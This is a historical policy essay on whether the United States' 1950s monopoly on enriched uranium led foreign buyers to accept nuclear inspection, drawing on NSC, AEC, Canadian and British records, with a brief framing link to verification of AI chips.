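# The US enriched-uranium monopoly and the acceptance of nuclear inspection, with its bearing on AI chip verification

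## Enriched fuel, inspection and the claim that one secured the other

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope U-235 in uranium above its natural level of about 0.7%. Most nuclear power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, and nuclear weapons need a far higher share. From 1955 the United States sold enriched uranium abroad under bilateral agreements that gave American inspectors the right to check how buyers used it. Until the 1970s no other country sold it to Western buyers in significant quantities.

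Those facts suggest but do not prove that buyers put up with inspection because they could get the fuel nowhere else. If that was the reason, countries with another source should have resisted inspection, and the rest should have grown more resistant once other sellers appeared. The answer matters for AI chips because the United States now leads in them and could make verification of their location and use a condition of sale, but supply from China and elsewhere is growing.

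### What enrichment does and who could do it

The chain reaction in an ordinary power reactor depends on U-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which the reactor's slow neutrons cannot split. Whether 0.7% is enough depends on the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. Graphite and heavy water (water whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium) absorb few neutrons, so a reactor with either one can run on natural uranium. Ordinary water absorbs more, so light-water reactors, which grew out of American submarine propulsion, need fuel enriched to about 3% U-235, according to *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979), a study for the US Department of Energy. A country that bought a light-water reactor was also committing itself to decades of buying enrichment, unlike one that bought a British graphite reactor or a Canadian heavy-water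 reactor.

The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to exploit the small difference in their mass. In the mid-1950s, gaseous diffusion was the only practical way to do that. The plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumps it against a porous barrier. Molecules containing U-235 are lighter, so they move slightly faster and get through slightly more often. The molecular weights are 349 and 352, which makes the ratio of speeds √(352/349), or about 1.0043. With a gain that small, even perfect barriers would need more than 300 passes in series to raise the U-235 content from 0.7% to 3%, and every pass takes compressors, cooling and electricity. Krass (1983) recalls in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* the usual assumption that only the wealthiest industrial countries could afford such a plant.

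The United States had three enrichment plants, all military. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reports in its *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (1980) that Oak Ridge began operating in 1945 and that Paducah and Portsmouth reached full production in 1954 and 1956. The Soviet Union probably started its first plant around 1950. After Washington refused to help, Britain brought its plant at Capenhurst into operation between 1954 and 1957 to make highly enriched uranium. These last dates come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose *A history of non-proliferation efforts* also records that France asked the British for a similar plant at the end of 1954 and that American objections ended the talks within months. Enrichment was scarce in large part because it was expensive and difficult,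 but American policy also helped keep it scarce.

Enrichers state their effort in separative work units, or SWU. A plant takes in a quantity F of feed and sends out a quantity P of product. It leaves a quantity W of depleted uranium, the "tails". Write x_f, x_p and x_w for the share of U-235 in each. Since no uranium disappears, the feed for a given product follows from the shares alone:

F/P = (x_p − x_w) / (x_f − x_w)

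The separative work is the "value" of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards infinity as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. It is dimensionless, so separative work is measured in kilograms.

Producing 1 kg of uranium at 3% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.2%, takes 2.8/0.511, or about 5.5 kg, of feed and leaves about 4.5 kg of tails. The values are V(0.03) = 3.27, V(0.002) = 6.19 and V(0.00711) = 4.87. The separative work is therefore 3.27 + 4.48 × 6.19 − 5.48 × 4.87, or about 4.3 SWU.

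The enricher can do less work by using more natural uranium and leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. With tails at 0.3%, the same kilogram takes 6.6 kg of feed and only 3.4 SWU. But even with unlimited natural uranium, the work never drops below about 1.8 SWU per kilogram, so a country rich in ore still had to find an enricher if it wanted light-water fuel.

Operators replace between a fifth and a third of a large reactor's fuel about once a year. Neff and Jacoby estimated that a quarter of the output of Eurodif, a French-led enrichment plant of the late 1970s, would sustain 23,000 megawatts of generating capacity. GAO put Eurodif's planned full output at 10.8 million SWU a year. These figures imply that a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 117,000 SWU a year. At 4.3 SWU per kilogram, that is enough for a reload of about 27 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3%, made from about 150 tonnes of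 natural uranium.

The same formula shows why enrichment caused concern. On the same assumptions, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, a typical weapons grade, takes about 227 SWU. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by GAO, a bomb needs about 15 kg, which would take about 3,400 SWU. The enrichment work that goes into a year's fuel for one large reactor could therefore produce enough material for more than thirty bombs. A buyer of an enrichment plant acquires that ability, but a buyer of 3% fuel does not, because the fuel can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

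### From secrecy to conditional supply

The United States at first refused to export enriched uranium. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned exports of fissionable material and postponed any sharing of industrial know-how until "effective and enforceable safeguards" existed. The Baruch Plan of the same year would have placed the whole industry, including fuel, under an international authority, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on when the Americans should give up their bombs. Secrecy did not stop other countries from developing nuclear technology. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952, using plutonium from reactors fuelled with natural uranium. Several European countries began civilian programmes without American help.

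In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower offered a different policy, under which countries that kept to peaceful uses would get fuel and help with research. The offer needed a new law, and the U.S. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. Under the Act, the government kept title to all enriched uranium and plutonium within the United States, and the President was to decide at least once a year how much to release for distribution. The Act allowed supply to other countries under controls, but the enrichment process stayed secret. SIPRI gives two motives for the secrecy: a national enrichment plant could give a country direct access to weapons-grade uranium, and it would also free the country from needing American fuel.

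The United States exported reactors and enriched uranium only to countries with which it had a bilateral "agreement for cooperation". It had concluded 22 of these by the end of 1955. GAO explains that an agreement did not generally oblige the United States to deliver anything; delivery required a separate supply contract and export licence. Under the usual terms, the buyer promised not to use the material in weapons, and not to transfer it without American consent. The United States could demand accounts and reports, send inspectors to the site, and require the return of its material if the buyer broke the agreement.

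The accounting, reporting and inspection are together called safeguards. They are meant to reveal a government's diversion of its fuel to a bomb early enough for others to react, and to deter diversion through the prospect of early detection, but they cannot physically prevent it. From the 1960s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body founded in 1957, gradually took over the work from American inspectors.

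### The claim and its rivals

In 1980, when the link between fuel and inspection was already failing, GAO gave the clearest official statement of it. GAO wrote that American policy from the mid-1950s to 1978 had rested on the belief that dominance in enrichment could bring other nations to accept stricter non-proliferation terms. It thought this reliance had made sense while the near-monopoly lasted but had by then become "outdated and unrealistic". In 1976 GAO had still called dominance in nuclear sales the best opportunity to promote non-proliferation, though it warned that a growing number of suppliers would make multilateral controls necessary. SIPRI likewise writes that dependence on American enrichment was supposed to play a central part in enforcing safeguards.

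All this is good evidence of what Washington expected. It is much weaker evidence of why buyers signed. For the fuel monopoly to explain their acceptance, four things have to be true:

1. Buyers disliked inspection, and would rather have had the same fuel without it.
2. They wanted enriched fuel enough to pay for it with more than money.
3. Only the United States would sell it to them.
4. They accepted inspection for that reason, and would otherwise have refused it.

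The evidence on whether governments disliked safeguards is mixed. In 1960 James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, reported continued opposition to IAEA safeguards from "important neutral and Soviet Bloc countries" (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). But according to Neff and Jacoby, many recipients were content with their American agreements when the United States reviewed the IAEA's role in 1961. A government could easily oppose an international inspectorate and still be comfortable with an American one.

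Buyers wanted enriched uranium because they had chosen reactors that burned it, and American terms helped shape that choice. The claim that there were no other sellers is better supported, provided it means that no other country would sell enriched uranium, not that no other country could make it. The Soviet Union had enrichment plants long before it sold enrichment to Western Europe. As late as 1979, Neff and Jacoby put the share of demand met by the United States, outside the centrally planned economies, at roughly 90%.

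The whole claim that enriched fuel secured inspection depends on what the buyers of 1955 would have done if there had been a second seller. Nobody can observe that, and their acceptance of inspection fits several other accounts just as well.

One rival explanation is subsidy. The American diffusion plants could produce far more than the military needed, and Washington offered the surplus cheaply to Western Europe. SIPRI credits that offer with discouraging a joint European enrichment plant in the late 1950s. From 1959 the US Export-Import Bank also lent money for reactors and fuel. Buyers may have accepted inspection because the price was good. The effect of subsidy is hard to separate from that of the monopoly, because low prices helped sustain the monopoly. The most informative cases would be buyers who could get fuel elsewhere at a similar price and with fewer conditions.

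Military protection is another possible explanation for the acceptance of inspection. Bell et al. (2023) list civilian nuclear cooperation among the instruments the United States has used against the spread of nuclear weapons, along with alliances, arms transfers, sanctions, sabotage and the cultivation of norms of restraint. A government that relied on American troops had reasons unrelated to fuel to do what Washington wanted. If this explanation is right, allies would have kept accepting inspection after other sellers entered the market, and any bargaining or refusal would have come from countries outside the alliances.

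Inspection may also have been too light to be worth resisting. The agreements gave the United States a say over reprocessing, the chemical step that recovers plutonium from spent fuel. But Neff and Jacoby observe that nobody saw this as a restriction on using plutonium as reactor fuel, since all sides expected that use. If the burden was slight, the first acceptances are weak evidence of the monopoly's power, which was not really tested until Washington asked for more.

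Finally, governments may have thought inspection was right, or accepted it so that their neighbours would be inspected too. By 1980 the Non-Proliferation Treaty had 114 parties, and those without nuclear weapons had agreed to IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, a much wider commitment than inspection of American fuel. But the treaty opened for signature only in 1968, so it is poor evidence of what governments believed in 1955. A country that accepted inspection while it had its own fuel would be better evidence.

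### Sovereign cost and the size of the lever

In all these explanations, buyers gave up something other than money, which Neff and Jacoby called a sovereign cost. Where there are few sellers, they argued, a seller can demand a political concession that limits the buyer's freedom to act, as well as money. Because the purchase is voluntary, there is a limit to what the seller can demand, just as there is a limit to the price a monopolist can charge. They distinguished sovereign cost from sovereign risk, the chance that the seller's government will change the terms later. Commercial contracts allocate the ordinary risks of trade quite well, but they offer no protection against a foreign government that overrides them. A prudent buyer therefore counts some expected tightening of the terms as part of the cost from the start.

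Their argument can be put as an inequality. Let U be what the American offer is worth to a buyer after paying the money price, s the sovereign cost of the inspection that comes with it, and A the worth of the buyer's best alternative, whether that is another seller, another kind of reactor, a plant of its own or no nuclear power at all. The buyer accepts inspection if

U − s ≥ A

so the most that the United States can ask is s = U − A.

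Suppose, using invented numbers, that the American offer is worth 100 to a buyer and a natural-uranium reactor is worth 70. The buyer will accept an inspection burden of up to 30. If a second enricher makes an offer worth 95 without inspection, that ceiling falls to 5, even though American fuel is still the better product. If the second enricher also requires inspection, with a burden of 20, the second enricher's offer is worth 75 and the American ceiling rises to 25.

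By this arithmetic, American power over a buyer depended less on having a monopoly than on how much better the American offer was than the buyer's next best option. Even a sole supplier has little power over a buyer who would be nearly as satisfied with a heavy-water reactor. A supplier with competitors keeps most of its power if they ask for similar conditions.

The rival explanations also fit into the inequality. Cheap fuel and cheap loans raise U. Military protection also raises it if the buyer thinks that refusing American terms would put that protection at risk. If inspection was light, s was small all along, and a government that believes in inspection may regard s as zero or even as a benefit. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the monopoly secured inspection, because a buyer will accept an inspection burden of 3 whether the ceiling is 5 or 30. The monopoly's effect is visible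 only where the burden was near the ceiling, or where the alternative changed and the terms did not.

The value of the buyer's alternative also changes over time. Neff and Jacoby point out that doing without the fuel can be very costly if a country has to do so suddenly, after investing in reactors that depend on it. Before construction, the buyer in the example can still choose natural uranium, an alternative worth 70. Once it has built a light-water reactor, it no longer has that option. If idling the plant is worth 20 (another invented figure) and nobody else sells enrichment, the ceiling rises from 30 to 80. A government that foresaw this had good reason to settle the terms before it built, or to build something else.

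### Why a fuel cut-off takes years to bite

Even with a ceiling of 80, a supplier that threatened to stop deliveries could not expect to get its way within weeks, because losing nuclear fuel supplies takes much longer to affect an economy than losing oil. Neff and Jacoby estimated that oil shortages rarely take more than three months to reach the economy after a supplier fails. For a complete interruption of uranium supply, they put the delay at three to six years in most major nuclear countries, and for an interruption of enrichment they expected a delay of several years. They called this the flywheel effect.

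A cutoff of nuclear fuel takes time to hurt, partly because the production chain is long. Producers have to mine the uranium, purify it, convert it to gas, enrich it and make it into fuel assemblies. This takes about three years for a first load and more than twenty months for a reload, so a good deal of fuel is already on its way at any moment. Losing an enricher hurts sooner than losing a mine because enrichment comes later in the chain, and only an interruption after fabrication could hurt as fast as an oil embargo.

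Fuel stocks add more time. Utilities ordered fuel as though their reactors would run at 75 to 80% of capacity, but the actual averages ranged from 42% in Japan in 1977 to 67% in West Germany in 1976. Reactors that ran less used less fuel and could often go two to ten months past their refuelling dates. Many utilities in industrial countries held one or two years' fuel in reserve, and some held more. Italy was an extreme case, because its quarter share of Eurodif would have sustained 23,000 megawatts while its nuclear capacity in the early to mid-1980s was at most 4,000.

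An operator can also make the fuel already in the core last longer by reducing output. Early in a fuel cycle, cutting output to 75% adds about four months, and cutting it to 50% adds perhaps twelve. Late in the cycle, the gain is only one to three months.

These figures date from the late 1970s, when reactor building had fallen behind schedule and unused fuel was piling up. The buyers of 1955 had no such stockpiles. Most of them also had no nuclear power stations, so an interruption in supply would have disrupted experiments rather than electricity generation.

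The delay gives a country with power reactors time to find another supplier, and how useful that time is depends on whether one exists. France decided in 1960 to build its own diffusion plant at Pierrelatte and brought it into operation between 1964 and 1967, four to seven years later. A country that began such a project on the day its deliveries stopped would probably have run out of fuel first. If a second enricher was already selling, the few years' delay was enough to sign a contract and take delivery.

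The threat of a cutoff therefore mattered most before fuel deliveries began. A utility had to invest heavily in a reactor years before it earned anything, and doubt about fuel supply put that investment at risk. Neff and Jacoby warned that fuel stockpiles protect against brief, occasional interruptions but do little for a buyer who believes that supply will be chronically unreliable.

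## The first US agreements, 1955 to 1958

Turkey signed the first agreement for cooperation, which took effect on 10 June 1955. Another 21 agreements followed that year, most of them within weeks. Of those still in force in mid-1958, 17 had taken effect between 12 July and 11 August 1955, according to the progress report that Lay sent to the National Security Council in 1958. Governments as different as Argentina, Israel and Pakistan accepted American conditions in the same month, apparently without much haggling. They could have signed quickly because they had no alternative or because they thought they were giving up very little.

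### What buyers received

By mid-1958 the United States had 41 agreements in force, with 39 countries and West Berlin. Of these, 29 covered only research reactors, which supply neutrons for experiments and training instead of electricity. The quantities of fuel were small. Brazil's research agreement entitled it to 6 kg of U-235, and in 1958 it asked for 12 kg. Enrichment was usually limited to 20%, which American officials did not consider weapons quality.

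President Eisenhower offered other countries far more U-235 than they took. *The United States Bilateral Agreements for Co-operation* (1957), a paper given to the American Society of International Law, records that he set aside 20,000 kg for foreign use in February 1956 and raised the total to 50,000 kg in July 1957. By the end of June 1959 only 286 kg, about 0.6% of the offer, had gone abroad, according to the report that Lay circulated that year.

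The *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2* (1957) lists the prices. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear programme, and NSC 5507/2 was the March 1955 policy paper governing civilian nuclear exports. In November 1956 Eisenhower approved a charge of about $16 a gram for uranium enriched to 20%, down from the $25 announced in August 1955, with proportionately lower charges for less enriched material. If the price was per gram of U-235, as was usual, Brazil's 6 kg would have been worth $96,000 at the new price and $150,000 at the old one. Buyers also had to pay to have the uranium hexafluoride made into finished fuel, but they got credit for any U-235 recovered after use.

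For power reactors, the AEC also promised fuel for roughly the economic life of the plant. This mattered more than a discount to a utility worried about a cutoff. The stated aim of these terms, including the price cut, was to treat foreign buyers as much like American ones as possible.

The United States also offered to buy back the plutonium that formed in American-fuelled reactors, at $12 a gram, and any uranium-233, a fissile isotope made from thorium, at $15, and promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. A reactor that made 185 kg of plutonium a year, the output Canadian officials expected from their first large power reactor, would earn about $2.2 million a year from these sales. Plutonium was also the material that worried the Americans most. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told the Council that inspection was mainly meant to keep plutonium made in civilian reactors out of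 weapons, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 347th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). Buyers that sold their plutonium back therefore earned money and had less to hide from inspectors.

The United States helped pay for research reactors with grants of $350,000 each. It committed eight in the six months to June 1958 and had awarded 19 by June 1959. A grant covered nearly half of the estimated cost of South Vietnam's project and about a third of Spain's, but only 8% of Sweden's $4.3 million and 3.5% of Belgium's $10 million. Power reactors received much less help at first. By February 1957, nobody had asked the Export-Import Bank for a power-reactor loan, and Washington had budgeted no grants. Subsidies may well have mattered to poorer countries, but they are a weak explanation for why Sweden or Belgium accepted inspection.

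The agreements also offered training and information. By February 1957, 116 students from 34 foreign countries had graduated from the AEC's reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, and the AEC was declassifying the information a country needed to design, build and run a civilian power reactor. A government could want an agreement for these things even if it had no immediate use for the fuel.

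### What buyers gave up

The agreements required more than American law did. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act required buyers to promise no military use or unauthorised transfer, but it does not mention visits by American inspectors. The inspection requirement came from NSC 5507/2, under which safeguards "ordinarily" required accounting, inspection, and the reprocessing of used fuel in American plants or under international arrangements acceptable to Washington. Because inspection was a matter of policy, officials could relax it for a favoured customer without amending Section 123.

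The clearest exchange of fuel for inspection came in March 1958, when the AEC offered fuel enriched to as much as 90% for research and materials-testing reactors. The higher enrichment made the reactors more efficient, and American manufacturers had struggled to make sound fuel elements at 20%. To get this fuel, a country had to limit each core to 8 kg of U-235 and accept the fuller safeguards that the United States wrote into power agreements. The reason for the tighter terms is obvious, since 8 kg is about half of the 15 kg that GAO gives for a bomb.

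The United States made little use of its inspection rights in the first years. By February 1957 it had carried out no inspections, because it had not yet shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched uranium to any country. Only twelve countries had ordered American research reactors by then, so many of the other countries with agreements had accepted inspection of reactors they did not yet have.

By June 1958 AEC teams had inspected the start-up and early operation of six American-built reactors abroad without difficulty. Officials still called inspection "potentially a serious political problem". They also doubted they could recruit and train enough inspectors for a worldwide system. They had commissioned a study of tamper-proof instruments that might do some of the inspecting. In October 1960 Lay reported that American safeguards applied to 62 facilities in 23 countries and that inspections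 were continuing "without incident".

The inspections passed without incident partly because the inspectors asked for little. In 1959 officials thought periodic visits and audits would be enough for the reactors due to start up in the next year or two, and expected to need resident inspectors only at complex installations such as reprocessing plants, which hardly any buyer had. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), a doctoral thesis on the history of safeguards, argues that the international system won wide acceptance because its designers compromised on control to protect national sovereignty. The early American inspections fit that account. They show that buyers would tolerate an occasional visit to a small reactor, but they are poor evidence of what buyers would have tolerated at a plant that separated plutonium.

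### What Washington wanted

In January 1955 the planners of American nuclear exports wrote that the country's capacity to produce U-235 gave it "a commanding international position" in nuclear power. But when the National Security Council discussed their draft two weeks later, nobody is on record as suggesting that the United States use that position to obtain inspection. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's worry that Atoms for Peace would turn out to be "a dud and a bluff". Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to attract young foreign leaders before the Soviet Union did. Eisenhower wanted to press ahead with nuclear power abroad.

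The policy that emerged had six objectives: preventing diversion, promoting American leadership, supporting nuclear progress in friendly countries, encouraging unity among those countries, keeping the Soviet Union from exploiting peaceful nuclear technology, and securing access to uranium ore. Most of these depended on willing customers. The United States stood to lose a good deal if buyers turned away, so it had its own reasons to ask for less inspection than they would have accepted, however much that was.

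American officials also came to see the monopoly as a handicap in selling reactors. In early 1957 the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission reported that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, did not want to become too dependent on the United States and seemed to be planning for uncontrolled sources of nuclear material. They noticed similar interests in France and West Germany, which were also strongly interested in reactors that used enriched uranium. In their 1958 report on NSC 5725/1, the policy paper that had replaced NSC 5507/2, officials acknowledged that countries might hesitate to commit to such reactors if only the United States sold the fuel.

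US officials responded with lower prices and long-term supply commitments, and by 1958 they believed that foreign planners were becoming more receptive. But the AEC was also working on technology that would have made buyers less dependent on American enrichment: heavy-water reactors that could run on natural uranium, and plutonium recycling, which might mean that a reactor needed enriched uranium only for its first load. SIPRI's 1983 judgement that this dependence was meant to underpin inspection is right about one part of American policy, but it omits how much officials were prepared to reduce the dependence to win orders.

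The United States did not yet accept at home the inspection it asked of other countries. In December 1957 the Council's planners proposed exploring IAEA inspection of American civilian facilities, on condition that Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The AEC objected. According to the State Department minutes, Strauss saw no sense in the idea if the United States meant to use civilian plutonium in weapons, and the Council deleted the proposal. By 1960 the United States had reversed its position and offered the IAEA four reactors to inspect, partly to show that inspection was not an unwarranted infringement of sovereignty, which suggests that other governments suspected it was.

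### The Canadian paper of September 1958

The Canadian Government's *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports* (1958) is the best contemporary evidence that buyers accepted inspection because they had no alternative. Canada, Britain and the United States had each agreed to set out their views on safeguards, and a Canadian diplomat sent this secret paper to an American delegate in Vienna on 24 September. Canada exported natural uranium, so its officials were mainly concerned with the plutonium that a buyer could make from it.

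The Canadians thought that probably no recipient would accept safeguards voluntarily on principle. They wrote that some had accepted them "lacking any alternative means of obtaining nuclear materials". India, Sweden and France had cut back their programmes or begun expensive production of their own rather than buy material under safeguards. Other countries were probably waiting to see how a working system turned out. The Canadians expected uncontrolled sources to appear in time, and every supplier to come under commercial and political pressure to relax its conditions.

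That forecast shaped their advice on how strict inspection should be. They estimated that a simple audit of operating records might detect the diversion of 25% of a reactor complex's output. Regular audits with spot checks might detect 5 to 10%, and a full-time resident staff about 2%. They assumed that a bomb needed 10 kg of plutonium. The planned CANDU power reactor would make 185 kg a year, so a country that diverted 5% would collect 9.25 kg a year, nearly enough for one bomb. At 2%, collecting enough for a bomb would take about 2.7 years, which the Canadians rounded down to two.

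They nevertheless recommended audits and spot checks. They expected the main extra expense to be travel, at $10,000 to $20,000 a year, and thought buyers would find the system "relatively inoffensive". The Canadians reasoned that many countries would accept safeguards at first to get their programmes started, but would try to escape them later if they proved burdensome. In Neff and Jacoby's terms, Canada wanted to impose a lower sovereign cost than buyers would have accepted in 1958, because it expected their alternatives to improve.

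The paper deserves weight because it was a secret document for allies who knew the trade. But it also argued for light safeguards, and the reluctance of buyers was one of its best arguments, so there was some reason to exaggerate that reluctance. It described other governments from the outside. It named three countries that had avoided safeguards, but none that had accepted them for lack of an alternative.

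Even the three avoiders, Sweden, France and India, were less clear-cut cases than the Canadians suggested. Sweden had had a research agreement with the United States since January 1956, and France had had one covering research and power since November 1956. Sweden took an American grant for a research reactor, and the United States supplied fuel for several French ones. Both governments accepted American conditions on limited supplies while keeping other parts of their programmes free of them. India had no such agreement, although it had bought American heavy water.

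"Nuclear materials" is also a wider category than enriched uranium. Canada and Britain attached safeguards to their exports as the United States did, so a buyer could have several sellers to choose from and still be unable to avoid inspection. By mid-1959 natural uranium was in surplus worldwide, so American officials were trying to hold the Western producers to a common position. The Canadian paper is good evidence that acceptance depended on what else buyers could get, but much weaker evidence that enriched uranium was what they couldn't get elsewhere.

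### Japan, Italy and Turkey

Examining individual buyers is a better test than generalising about all of them. American reports from the period are more reliable on what these governments did than on why, but the governments' actions are still informative.

Japan looks most like a government that disliked the terms and signed anyway. It already had a research agreement, and it concluded a power agreement in 1958 only after long negotiations. It had asked for 7,000 kg of U-235 and got 2,700 kg over ten years, because the Americans did not think all of its projects were firm enough. So far this fits the monopoly explanation quite well.

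Japan's other choices are harder to explain if it accepted inspection only to get enriched uranium. It arranged to buy a 150-megawatt British reactor that ran on natural uranium, although the British draft agreement contained safeguards comparable to the American ones. In the autumn of 1958 it volunteered to let the IAEA take over the inspections under its American agreement. It also received the first reactor fuel transferred under IAEA safeguards, three tons of natural uranium donated by Canada. Japanese officials seem to have minded dependence on the United States more than they minded inspection.

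Italian utilities could choose among several sellers. SENN, an electricity group, received proposals from American, British, French and Canadian manufacturers for a large plant in southern Italy and chose an American boiling-water reactor. It could instead have chosen a reactor that needed no enriched fuel, as Italy's publicly owned AGIP Nucleare did when it turned to Britain for a 200-megawatt plant.

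American officials attributed their success in such contests to advanced technology, manufacturers' guarantees and generous financing, which the British complained was unfair. The quality of the American offer explains SENN's choice better than the lack of another supplier of enriched uranium, because SENN became tied to enriched fuel only after it chose a boiling-water reactor.

The alliance is the most likely explanation in Turkey's case. In February 1955 Eisenhower told the Council that he wanted to move quickly with the Turks, who were strong allies and badly needed more power. Their agreement was in force four months later. Yet Turkey does not appear among the buyers of American research reactors in February 1957 or among the countries that had received reactor grants by June 1959. It had apparently granted inspection rights over reactors that it had not ordered. Turkey gave up almost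 nothing by doing so, and its agreement is therefore weak evidence of what it would have conceded for fuel that it urgently needed.

### Euratom's own inspectors

The United States gave its most lenient inspection terms to its largest customer, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had formed Euratom in January 1958. Within months, American and European officials had planned a million kilowatts of American-designed reactors by 1963. The United States would sell Euratom 30,000 kg of U-235 over twenty years, about eleven times Japan's allotment, with payment deferred on the first 9,000 kg. It would also lend up to $135 million of the estimated $350 million capital cost, and for ten years it would guarantee the life of the fuel elements and a ceiling on the cost of making them.

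The United States let Euratom run its own safeguards, even though no other Western supplier could have provided enriched uranium on that scale. This suggests that the monopoly did not determine the terms, since the Americans should otherwise have insisted on their own inspectors. The two sides would agree on the principles, consult often, and verify that the system was effective by scientific methods that both had approved. The United States could end the programme if Euratom did not follow the principles.

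The negotiators gave political reasons for this arrangement. The six countries had close ties to the United States through NATO, and Washington had long supported institutions that promoted European unity. They thought inspection by the IAEA was politically infeasible for the time being. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's director general, argued that his agency should do the inspecting. He secured a first option for the IAEA on any surplus plutonium and a promise that Euratom would aim for a reasonably compatible system. The negotiators also expected complaints from countries whose agreements had different safeguards.

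The United States may have had much less leverage over Europe than the quantity of fuel suggests, because Europe had better alternatives than most buyers. A French pilot diffusion plant had started up in December 1957, and France was planning a larger one, alone or with its neighbours. Britain was selling natural-uranium reactors, and by 1959 Western Europe had a large surplus of coal. The first round of invitations to build reactors under the joint programme produced only one qualifying project, the SENN plant, which was already under way. The Americans' stated reasons suggest that they had enough leverage and chose not to use it. But weak leverage and a wish to please allies would both have led to lenient terms, and the American reports are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

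The Europeans were still inspected, under safeguards they had included in their plans for Euratom by early 1957, before the joint programme existed. By 1960 Euratom's inspectors were working in three-man teams of mixed nationality, and nobody had objected to the visits or to the inspectors' nationalities. Neighbours who wanted to monitor one another would do this even if fuel were plentiful. The evidence is ambiguous, because the Europeans were already counting on American industry when they made their plans. But Euratom's arrangement and Japan's offer to the IAEA both suggest that the loss of sovereignty from inspection depended largely on who did the inspecting.

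### A necessary condition or the chief cause?

In the 1950s some countries could get at least small amounts of enriched uranium from suppliers other than the United States. Britain supplied the fuel for India's first research reactor. The Soviet Union provided research reactors to Egypt and Yugoslavia, and by mid-1959 it had offered technical help, in some cases including nuclear equipment, to at least 14 other countries outside its bloc. Eight of those 14, among them Norway, Japan and Greece, had American agreements in force. An offer of training was worth less than a fuel contract, and Soviet help had political drawbacks. Still, some governments that accepted American conditions on research fuel had at least the beginnings of an alternative, so the US monopoly was probably not necessary for acceptance in every case.

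The US monopoly was probably necessary to get buyers to accept inspection for fuel on the scale that power stations needed. India's determination to avoid safeguards, and the Canadian forecast that others would try to shed them, are good reasons to think that some buyers would have taken fuel without conditions if anyone had sold it. Without the monopoly, or an agreement among suppliers to impose similar terms, the United States could not have counted on keeping nearly all of the West's enriched uranium under some form of inspection.

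The American and Canadian papers of 1955 to 1958 contain no clear case of a government that wanted to refuse inspection but accepted it to get the fuel, which is the evidence needed to show that the monopoly was the chief cause of acceptance. India, the most determined opponent, stayed out. France and Sweden accepted the conditions for limited purposes and looked for other sources for the rest. Many of the governments that signed readily had little or nothing to inspect. In these years the monopoly seems to have separated willing buyers from unwilling ones more than it changed anyone's mind. Large, continuing deliveries to power reactors would test its influence more seriously, and in the biggest such deal of the period the United States gave way on who would do the inspecting.

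## Britain, Canada and Sweden: other suppliers and other reactors

In the late 1950s a government could have nuclear power without enriched uranium. British firms sold graphite reactors that ran on natural uranium, and Canada exported natural uranium and was developing heavy-water reactors that would use it. The State Department reported that during 1958 the British contracted to sell two large reactors, a 200-megawatt plant for Italy's AGIP Nucleare and a 150-megawatt plant for Japan. Canadian government officials that year still expected to wait several years before exporting heavy water or reactors.

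A buyer could therefore avoid the American monopoly by choosing a different reactor. The terms that Britain and Canada set determined whether the buyer also avoided inspection.

### Why Capenhurst did not become a rival

Britain could also enrich uranium. Its Capenhurst plant in Cheshire supplied civil research as well as weapons, according to Hansard (1962), the parliamentary record. Wikipedia's *Capenhurst nuclear site* puts the plant's capacity at 100,000 SWU a year until 1958 and 325,000 from 1959 to 1961. A 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor needs about 117,000 SWU a year, so even at the higher capacity the plant could have fuelled fewer than three, with nothing left for bombs.

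When the British military needed less enriched uranium, the government cut production instead of looking for customers abroad. Civil demand was then very small. In 1962 ministers decided to stop making highly enriched uranium and to make only enough slightly enriched uranium to maintain the technology. The cuts were complete by the end of 1963 and, on Wikipedia's figures, left capacity at about 30,000 SWU a year. The plant stayed open to meet any later increase in civil or military demand, as a minister explained in Hansard (1962).

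That demand came from British power stations. In December 1965 Frank Cousins, the Minister of Technology, announced that the government would modernise Capenhurst to supply the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a new British design that burned slightly enriched uranium (Hansard, 1965). Britain planned 8,000 megawatts of new nuclear capacity by 1975, which would need several hundred tons of fuel a year.

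Cousins admitted that American enriched uranium would be cheaper at first. He put the gap at about 10%, and an opposition spokesman put it at 15%. American plants were far larger and used cheaper electricity. The government still chose to spend £13.5 million on Capenhurst, partly to save on imports and keep its expertise, and partly because it saw obvious disadvantages in depending completely on a foreign supplier.

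Britain hoped that exports of enriched uranium would come in the 1970s. "At present, there is only one market for this fuel," Cousins said, evidently meaning the American one. The modified plant opened in 1968 and cost about £15 million, according to Hansard's *Gaseous diffusion enrichment plant*. A year later the government was planning to add gas centrifuges, but these were meant to meet Britain's own needs, according to Hansard (1969). British enrichment became a serious export business only through Urenco, the centrifuge consortium that Britain formed with West Germany and the Netherlands.

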